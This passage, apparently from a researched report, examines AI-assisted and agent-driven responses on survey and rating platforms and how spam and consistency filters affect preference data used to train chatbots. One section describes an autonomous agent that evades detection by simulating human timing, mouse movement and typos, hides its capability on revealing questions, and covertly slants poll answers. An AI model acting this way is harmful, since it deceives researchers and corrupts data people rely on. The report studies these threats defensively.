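| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5% |

In the standard five-minute version, 40.8% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. People in one household or office can have such addresses, but so can one person running several accounts. If that happened here, the 41 flagged accounts belonged to fewer than 41 people, and the share of workers flagged may differ from the 83.7% of accounts flagged.

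The approval threshold was the same on both platforms, yet five out of six accounts that met it on Mechanical Turk showed signs of AI use. Buyers seldom reject bad work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that buyers on Prolific approved 99.6% of submissions made with ChatGPT's help and 99.7% of the others. At those rates, a worker who used ChatGPT on every task would still clear a 98% threshold, so the threshold probably isn't why Prolific's figure was low.

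Suspected AI use was far lower on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Prolific's identity checks. Prolific also uses more than 50 screening checks and software that looks for AI-written text, according to *The AI agent debate in online research*, an open letter by its chief executive (Bradley, 2026). The two platforms also attract different workers and have different reputations among buyers, and Mechanical Turk had a quality problem long before chatbots. To isolate the effect of identity checks, a platform would have to require them of a randomly chosen group of new members and compare that group's work with the work of other new members.

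Asking people not to use AI may have helped, but the numbers are too small to tell. Four people were flagged, all in the group that wasn't asked. If the request had made no difference, all four would still have been in the same group about 12% of the time. The ten-minute survey, which also lacked the request, had only one suspect.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. The page recorded no keystrokes for about 13.7% of participants, perhaps because they had disabled the script, though one of them submitted a 72-word answer. The two groups may overlap. Xu and Malkin tried each measure on only one platform, and they think a block might work better on people who intend to do the task properly.

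They had no independent record of who had used AI. Their rules would wrongly flag some people who drafted answers in a word processor, and miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. Two researchers who rated the answers by eye thought 11 of the 46 flagged participants were human, and suspected six people the rules had not flagged. Errors of that size matter for the 8% figure, which represents only four people, but could hardly explain the gap between the platforms.

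### The dispute over autonomous agents

Xu and Malkin found no sign that software had taken their survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that software could do this. His agent passes each question to a language model along with an invented person's age, education, income, home state and earlier answers. It then waits for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse and types the answer one letter at a time, with occasional typos.

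Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). On another question, where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. It also declined nearly all the tasks that would have shown it was too capable to be human, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

The agent also slanted its answers when instructed to favour one party, while still reporting its invented person's party affiliation. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. A few accounts can likewise reverse a narrow majority in preference data.

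But Westwood tested his agent on his own surveys. He acknowledges that an attacker would also need to obtain accounts on a survey panel and be selected for the right poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think this is most of the difficulty. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates in a panel without human involvement. Westwood showed only that the second is possible. To stay on a panel, an agent would need a credible history and would have to pass checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys.

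*PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected this reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Prolific, because Westwood's design shows that taking a survey is different from joining a panel.

CloudResearch requires a government ID and a matching selfie. It argues that an AI agent would need a stolen identity or a compromised account to get onto the platform, but a rented account would also work.

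Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, and ran an automated check for signs that software was operating the survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, and about 16% of 400 on Mechanical Turk. The paper's abstract gives a range of 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk.

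Even those suspected bots looked like old-fashioned scripted ones. Their answers were inconsistent and showed little understanding, whereas AI agents that the researchers ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure.

Prolific paid for the study, and Gordon works there. The company also built the detector, sells it to customers, and promises to refund twice the cost of any response in which an agent turns up. It hasn't let outside researchers examine the detector, which is one reason Westwood doubts the findings. He had declined an invitation to join the study. (Rothschild and colleagues complain in turn that Westwood has withheld his code.)

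In a pilot, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. This is good evidence that it recognizes the five agents tested, which were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one made by Prolific, but the pilot didn't include Westwood's agent. If a similar agent had gone undetected, its answers would have looked like those of a good human respondent, so the poor quality of the responses that were caught is weak evidence of the quality of any that were missed.

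*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reported higher numbers using different tests. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The rates were 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, according to the Association for Psychological Science. If people at home fail as rarely as people tested in person, and agents always fail, about 4% of the Prolific participants were agents. But people at home are probably more distracted and so fail more often, which would lower the estimate.

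Both teams found Mechanical Turk far worse than Prolific, and neither found that agents had become dominant on the better platforms. These results describe the platforms only at the time they were measured. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

Some commercial agents refuse to fill in surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three of them to complete the drone survey. Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Claude often completed the ordinary version. When the survey asked for human answers, Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity completed it in 7 of 30 attempts. Telling Claude and Perplexity to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the ordinary version. Such refusals may deter casual cheats, but Westwood's prompt got several commercial models to pose as people.

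Human carelessness currently seems to be a larger problem than bots or AI-written answers. Gordon and colleagues found that direct panels, where a company recruits and manages its own participants, gave much better human data than marketplaces, which pool participants from many suppliers. This difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers. Bradley puts the cost of one respondent who meets a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific is a direct panel and benefits from this comparison. As with Xu and Malkin's result, the platforms being compared differ in much more than whether they check ID.

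### Why estimates range from 1% to 84%

Xu and Malkin found signs of AI help in 83.7% of Mechanical Turk accounts, while Gordon and colleagues found that only 16% appeared to be run by software. Both figures can be right because the studies measured different things. Xu and Malkin would flag a worker who copies each question into ChatGPT and pastes back the answers, but Gordon and colleagues' agent check should not, because a human is operating the page. The two surveys also took place months apart, with different people.

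| Source | What it measures | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Participants who pasted in text or admitted AI use | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses apparently completed by software | 11–16% | At most 1% per platform |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Participants who failed tests meant to expose agents | About 40% | 6% on Prolific |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions to which ChatGPT contributed | Not studied | 1% on Prolific |

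The last row is based on the most direct evidence. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and records of 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer, based on the conversations that took place during each task. The model's classifications matched a human coder's on 88 of 100 sampled tasks.

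ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions, but 68% of workers had used it for at least one. Both figures are possible because the average worker in the sample had made more than 1,700 submissions. The share of people who have ever cheated can therefore be many times larger than the share of the data they have affected.

Measures that rely on copying and pasting can overcount AI use. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that up to 45% of participants copied or pasted something, but many of them may not have used a chatbot. Self-reports can undercount AI use. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants said they used AI to write responses or pick multiple-choice answers. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI for the drone survey, including the five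 whom the rules had flagged.

### What carries over to preference data

A rater who compares two chatbot responses often submits only a click. Xu and Malkin's rules will not flag a rater who copies both responses into another chatbot and follows its choice, because the rater never pastes outside text into the platform. The platform could flag copying alone, but honest raters also copy text, for example to run code or look up a claim.

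Buyers would have little else to go on. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. Their most common clues were a chatbot-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 63.6%. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer the survey itself.)

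Answers given by clicking have no writing style to analyze, and response time is doubtful evidence of bots or AI use. The participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, versus six for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested, based on patterns in response times, that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, objected that unusual timing doesn't imply bots, and Van der Stigchel and colleagues (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, conceded that their markers were insufficient.

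Chat histories avoid this problem because they record the request for help. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, and 55.1% involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. So people ask ChatGPT which option to pick, even when the question is about their own opinion. Prolific's AI-text detector covers only open-ended answers, and buyers approved 99.7% of the assisted submissions with fixed-format answers.

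Such cases made up only about 0.5% of all submissions, but the rate for preference data could be quite different. ChatGPT use was more common on longer or better-paid tasks. Preference tasks can be long and well paid, such as when a professional is hired to compare two long technical answers. The histories also left out other chatbots, although 76.5% of these workers regularly used at least one. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users are presumably more inclined than other workers to use it on a task.

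The high figures for Mechanical Turk don't carry over directly to preference data either. On a multiple-choice reading comprehension question, 67.4% of the participants Xu and Malkin flagged were right, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Every chatbot they tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the writing and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. In preference data, such people would add mostly random noise rather than a chatbot's consistent preferences. This reading is tentative because 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and may simply have been less careful than people on Prolific.

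How much AI use matters depends on which estimate is most accurate. Suppose people choose short and long responses equally often, while a popular chatbot chooses the long one 80% of the time. The table treats each published estimate as if it were the share of preference labels that came from the chatbot.

| Share of labels from the chatbot | Where the figure comes from | Votes for the long response | Reward gap |
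|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ChatGPT histories on Prolific | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| 8% | Pasted text on Prolific | 52.4% | 0.10 |
| 33% | Lower estimate for summaries on Mechanical Turk | 59.9% | 0.40 |
| 83.7% | Pasted text or admitted use on Mechanical Turk | 75.1% | 1.10 |

A developer could ignore the first row. In the last, the reward model would have learned mostly the chatbot's taste.

The problem may be easier to fix than the average rate suggests, because a few people cause most of it. Of the 408 workers Sehgal and colleagues studied, the 21 who used ChatGPT on the most submissions accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. A platform that could identify such workers, ban them and enforce one account per person would prevent much of this use.

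Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only those who do well. This should remove careless participants, but it may not remove raters who consult a good chatbot, because they may do very well.

A platform collecting preference data could instead plant pairs of responses where most people choose one and most chatbots choose the other. Xu and Malkin found a similar split by accident when they asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153.

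Suppose typical honest raters pick the chatbots' favourite on 20% of such pairs, while raters who rely on a chatbot pick it on 90%. If the platform bans anyone who picks it on at least seven pairs out of ten, it will catch almost 99% of the chatbot users and ban fewer than one in a thousand typical honest raters. But some honest raters like the style that chatbots tend to pick. If they pick the chatbots' favourite on 60% of the pairs, the same rule will ban 38% of them.

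## Reanalyses of how spam filters treat honest disagreement

The number of honest raters a spam filter removes depends on how often they disagree with each other, which is often in preference data.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that record each rater's choice separately. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as a disagreement if raters differed on which response was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. They found disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

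| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the responses answered a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a careful rater could prefer either. The causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the three readers agreed on them only moderately, but carelessness alone would not produce this pattern.

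Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who created CrowdTruth, argued in 2015 that the idea of one correct label is a myth. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that variation between raters is often informative, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) recount in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. In *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, Balayn and Bozzon (2019) discarded this variation by training a model on majority votes about whether Wikipedia comments were toxic. The model was least accurate at predicting the opinions of the raters who most often disagreed with the majority.

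Disagreement between raters is more likely to be meaningful if each rater would give the same answer when asked again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point, although different raters agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning.

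*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found much less stability when two raters scored the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, but with their own earlier scores at only 0.58 and 0.42. The raters had first differed by more than 50 points on some of these texts, so some convergence was likely. Still, not all of their first scores reflected settled views.

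### Filters tested on known spam

To test a spam filter, researchers need data in which someone has already identified the spam raters. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. For most of the others, the creators had no record of who the spammers were or no longer had their answers. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have no spam labels, so the test did not cover comparisons between chatbot responses.

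The first usable dataset was DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. For this dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. The second was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences.

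Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters separately by MACE's competence score, CrowdTruth's quality score, and average Cohen's kappa with every other rater. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two raters each call 80% of conversations safe, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their kappa is 0.5.

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is often low on subjective tasks even when the raters are honest. It is 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, in a version that counts large disagreements more heavily. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for an emotion-label dataset and 0.46 for a hate-speech dataset.

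The researchers removed the lowest-ranked raters, a few more at a time, and compared the results with removing raters at random.

| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spam | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Raters classified correctly if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |
| Filters that improved on this | MACE and kappa, when removing under 10% | None |

Removing nobody is a strong baseline because most raters are honest. Compared with that baseline, a filter makes one more correct decision for each spammer it removes and one fewer for each honest rater it removes, so it does better only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

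MACE and kappa did best on DICES when they removed 2–4% of raters, or about two to five people. That left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline, as random removal did. No filter beat the baseline on the survey at any setting, so at least half of the people removed were honest in every case.

Fleisig and colleagues also measured how far each item's average label was from the average among honest raters. On the survey, this error changed little until the three filters had removed about 5% of raters, and then it grew. On DICES, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth, though every method eventually increased it.

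Like weighting, removing dissenters shrinks a minority's share of the labels and raises measured agreement among the remaining raters. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that filtering raised one agreement score from 0.38 to 0.49, but notes that the higher score describes only the remaining data and does not correct the original one.

### Why spammers can look more reliable than honest raters

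The filters performed poorly partly because many spammers did not answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues used entropy to measure how varied each rater's answers were. Entropy is zero for someone who always gives the same answer and highest for someone who uses every option equally often. Most spammers had entropy and filter scores similar to those of honest raters. The spammers who stood out had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer throughout.

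An account that always gives the same answer can get a high agreement score. If 70% of honest raters call each conversation safe and 30% call it unsafe, two honest raters chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, while an account that always answers "safe" will agree with an honest rater 70% of the time.

To test this, the researchers created two kinds of artificial spammer. Some answered at random, and all three filters detected them well. Others always gave the most common answer in the dataset. MACE identified these perfectly on DICES, but CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody, even though kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement. All three failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated the spammers' fixed answer as correct and gave them high competence scores.

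The labels that mark real people as spammers are uncertain. Aroyo and colleagues flagged DICES raters for signs of low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Someone who gives only one label has zero entropy by definition, so the finding that identifiable spammers are less random results partly from how the researchers chose them.

Giving all 350 conversations the same label, whether "safe" or "unsafe", is strong evidence of spam, because experts considered more than 40% of them benign and a fifth extremely harmful. Speed is weaker evidence, since some honest people read fast. If the 19 include such people, the filters are better at finding spam than they appear. The 104 raters counted as honest could also include someone who clicked at random at a normal pace or copied a chatbot's choices. The measured drift in average labels depends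 on the same classification. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misclassification and recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as timing and test questions with known answers.

### Allowing each group its own answer

One way to avoid mistaking honest dissenters for spammers is to look for systematic disagreement between groups of raters. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE so that each group can have its own correct label for an item. A rater then looks like a spammer only if their answers differ from those of their own group.

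Researchers tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two similar methods remained accurate for the majority but became steadily less accurate for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

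On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of how each group would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues found that many of the offensiveness examples were highly subjective. People in the same group may disagree about whether swearing in an encouraging message is offensive, and NUTMEG still treats such disagreement as spam.

The method also needs more labels per item when a group is small. For a group that makes up 30% of raters, it reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item. For a group of 10%, it needed more than 15 to do as well. With five labels per item, a 10% group contributes no label to about 59% of items and only one label to another 33%. In that second case, a single account represents the whole group, so one person who lies about their background or holds several accounts can badly distort the record of the group's views.

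### Filtering raters by their consistency with themselves

A platform can also check whether each rater gives the same answer to the same question twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should do this before deciding how to combine people's preferences, because some raters may not have any.

They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost randomly from one interview to another.

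The second idea is the constructed preference, which a person forms only when asked and which depends on what they notice at that moment. For example, someone may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B a higher numerical score. But a rater who prefers A in 75% of contexts still has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. They would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, which contain no information about what people value.

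The reanalyses' clearest examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the responses. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater gave identical responses from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points. They considered 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be signs of confusion or inattention, and one to be a real but unsettled opinion.

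These proportions are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers looked only at cases where scores had changed. They also classified each case partly by whether a stable preference seemed plausible, which helps explain why they counted all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Some raters may have had a reason to change their score, because PRISM begins each conversation by showing responses from several models together, and a greeting may look worse beside a better one.

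### Did the consistency filter correct the data?

The evidence on filtering comes from a different dataset, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) introduced in *PluriHarms*. They asked 100 people on Prolific to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure consistency in another way. They grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

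inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

The random sets contain as many scores as the theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a ratio well below 1 as consistent and a ratio near 1 as a sign that the rater's preferences are weak or absent.

This measures whether people give similar scores to different prompts on the same theme, which a careful rater might have good reason not to do. Suppose two people each score five prompts about children and five about money, with each set ranging from harmless to dangerous.

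| Rater | Scores for prompts about children | Scores for prompts about money | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each prompt by its severity | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.1 |
| Judges only by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

The filter would keep the second rater and could remove the first, who paid more attention to the prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues state in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed results support smaller effects. The more consistent half of raters scored harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and this difference is the shift reported in the abstract. The overall mean lies about midway between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only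 about 6.6 points.

To test the majority judgments, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. The majority judgment flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the headline figure comes from. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen borderline prompts, with 84% in the middle of their intended range of harm. Changing the pool of raters would probably flip fewer judgments on a more ordinary set of prompts.

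These shifts would be corrections if inconsistent raters had overlooked real dangers. That is possible, because someone who skims a technical request may miss its purpose. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

But the filter also selects people by opinion. Raters' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm score, so removing inconsistent raters mostly removes lenient ones. The scale may cause part of this correlation. A strict rater who scores every dangerous request near 100 has little room to vary within a dangerous theme, while a lenient one who saves high scores for the worst requests varies much more. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which makes it less likely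 that the filter excludes a particular social group. But the filter can still make the remaining raters stricter than the people they are supposed to represent.

Without an independent standard, researchers cannot tell from the shift in ratings whether the filter corrected them or introduced new bias, and the way it measures consistency makes new bias at least as plausible. Experts also labelled all the conversations in DICES for safety, so researchers could partially test this by checking whether the consistent raters agree with the experts more often. This would only help where the experts' judgment is the right standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

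### Asking the same question twice

A direct test would show the same rater the same comparison again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Which pairs a platform repeats matters as much as how many. Suppose it repeats 20 pairs and requires raters to make the same choice both times on at least 15. Someone who clicks at random will pass only 2% of the time. But an honest rater who chooses A over B 75% of the time will make the same choice twice on only 62.5% of such pairs (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). If all 20 pairs are this close, that rater will fail 82% of the time. The platform should therefore repeat pairs on which most attentive people have a clear preference, and should not treat changes of mind on close pairs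 as misconduct.

Even a well-designed test of self-consistency measures something different from agreement with others.

| Rater | Agreement with others | Same choice on repeated clear pairs | Proof of personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with firm minority views | Often fails | Passes | Passes |
| Honest, but unsure on many pairs | May fail | Usually passes | Passes |
| Clicks at random | Fails | Fails | Passes |
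| Always picks the longer response | Often passes | Passes | Passes |
| Copies a chatbot's choices | Often passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| One person with five identical accounts | Often passes | Passes if the choices follow a fixed rule | Keeps one account |

Self-consistency checks are fairer to dissenters, but a careful cheat can pass them by following any fixed rule. Reversing the order of the responses exposes people who always click the first one. It may also expose some chatbots that favour a response because of its position, but it doesn't detect a preference for longer responses.

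Neither signal shows whether raters understood the question as the developer intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that if stressful work changes many raters' preferences in the same direction, their agreement will stay high while the data become biased. They have not yet tested this. Repeated pairs could detect such a change only if raters saw the same pair before and after the stress affected them.

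Proof of personhood can remove duplicate accounts without examining anyone's opinions. It does not penalize honest dissenters, and the platform does not have to decide whether five matching sets of answers come from one cheater or from five people who think alike.

A personhood check cannot find inattentive people. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 different raters for DICES, so a personhood check would have admitted all 19 whom they later removed. Asking raters to judge the same pair twice could identify some inattentive raters, provided the same person answers both times. If two people with different tastes share an account, their answers will seem inconsistent even if both are careful. The platform would need to check who is working before it could tell a shared account from a careless rater.

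## Who the raters are and whom verification leaves out

A personhood check changes preference data if the people it turns away would have judged differently from the people it lets in. The size of the effect depends on how much groups of raters differ. Researchers have measured these differences mainly in ratings of offensive language and chatbot safety.

### Differences between groups of raters

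Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES, a collection of chatbot safety ratings, to compare groups of raters. They recruited people from twelve groups, crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. Removing spam raters changed the makeup of this pool, because it took out 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, leaving 47 men and 57 women.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Black raters called this unsafe more often than White raters did (70% versus 36%). The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and the typical gap was much smaller. Across all the conversations, neither race nor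 gender had a clear effect by itself.

Combinations of traits mattered more than individual traits. By the model's estimate, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. The estimates rest on few people, since the whole sample included only 24 East Asian raters. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but their text and one of their captions give opposite directions for it.

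This study doesn't make clear how much of the variation in ratings demographics explain. A model based only on which rater and which conversation each rating came from accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Those added factors could account for 28% by themselves, but that figure includes the phase of collection, which had the largest effect.

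In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their demographics. They asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 social media posts, then gave them questionnaires on subjects such as free speech and racism. The table shows how each trait related to ratings of the five posts that were prejudiced against Black people.

| Trait | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
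|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 |
| Being a woman | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 |
| Being Black | d = 0.30 | Not significant |

Black raters gave anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters gave them 3.59. In a pool that was 85% White and 13% Black, a gap of that size accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings, while raters' scores for racist beliefs account for 26%. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, the belief scores again predicted ratings of anti-Black posts, though less strongly.

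An identity document usually shows someone's age and nationality, but not their views on free speech. So a platform could verify every rater's documents and still know little about the traits that mattered most here.

### Whose favourite model wins

Most of this work concerns toxicity, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) directly studied preferences between chatbots. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. Many of the conversations concerned values or controversial topics.

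The ranking of the 21 models changed depending on which group of participants was counted. One model dropped seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only those in Africa were. Some of this variation is noise, because even random samples of 100 participants often differed on which of the top ten models was best.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew up to 100 people from the American or British sample, used their average ratings to choose a model, and calculated how well that choice suited other people. In the American sample, choices by men alone were worse for the population than choices by a representative group. Choices by 100 White people looked slightly better for the population as a whole but were worse for people who were not White.

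No choice of raters would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the participant's favourite in only 45% of the comparisons that included it.

PRISM also shows the limits of recruiting through a platform. Outside Britain and the United States, Prolific's workers were mostly in Europe and North America, so Kirk and colleagues set quotas to balance the regions. The final sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

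### Why demographics predict individuals poorly

Newer studies have made demographic effects look less dependable. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four datasets of harmful language with models that allowed for each rater's general tendency to score high or low. In two of the datasets, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. One of these was POPQUORN, whose creators had found such effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest the results may differ because their models allowed for individual raters. Without that allowance, fifty ratings from one strict woman can look like fifty separate pieces of evidence that women are strict.

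Traits still mattered in combination with one another or with particular texts. For example, older raters in POPQUORN reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones did. In another dataset, the best predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both questions come close to asking for the rating itself, so this result is less informative than it seems.

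In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help predict individual ratings. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering politeness, offensiveness, sentiment, intimacy and safety. For raters in the training data, including their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, but including an ID number for each rater improved them much more. For new raters, the demographic traits barely improved predictions.

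Two other papers report similar findings. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the effect of identity depends on the task and is inconsistent for less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

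*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports more optimistic results. Its model places raters who label alike close together, and several demographic traits formed visible patterns among 2,316 raters of hate speech. But the model receives those traits as its input, so some clustering by trait is expected.

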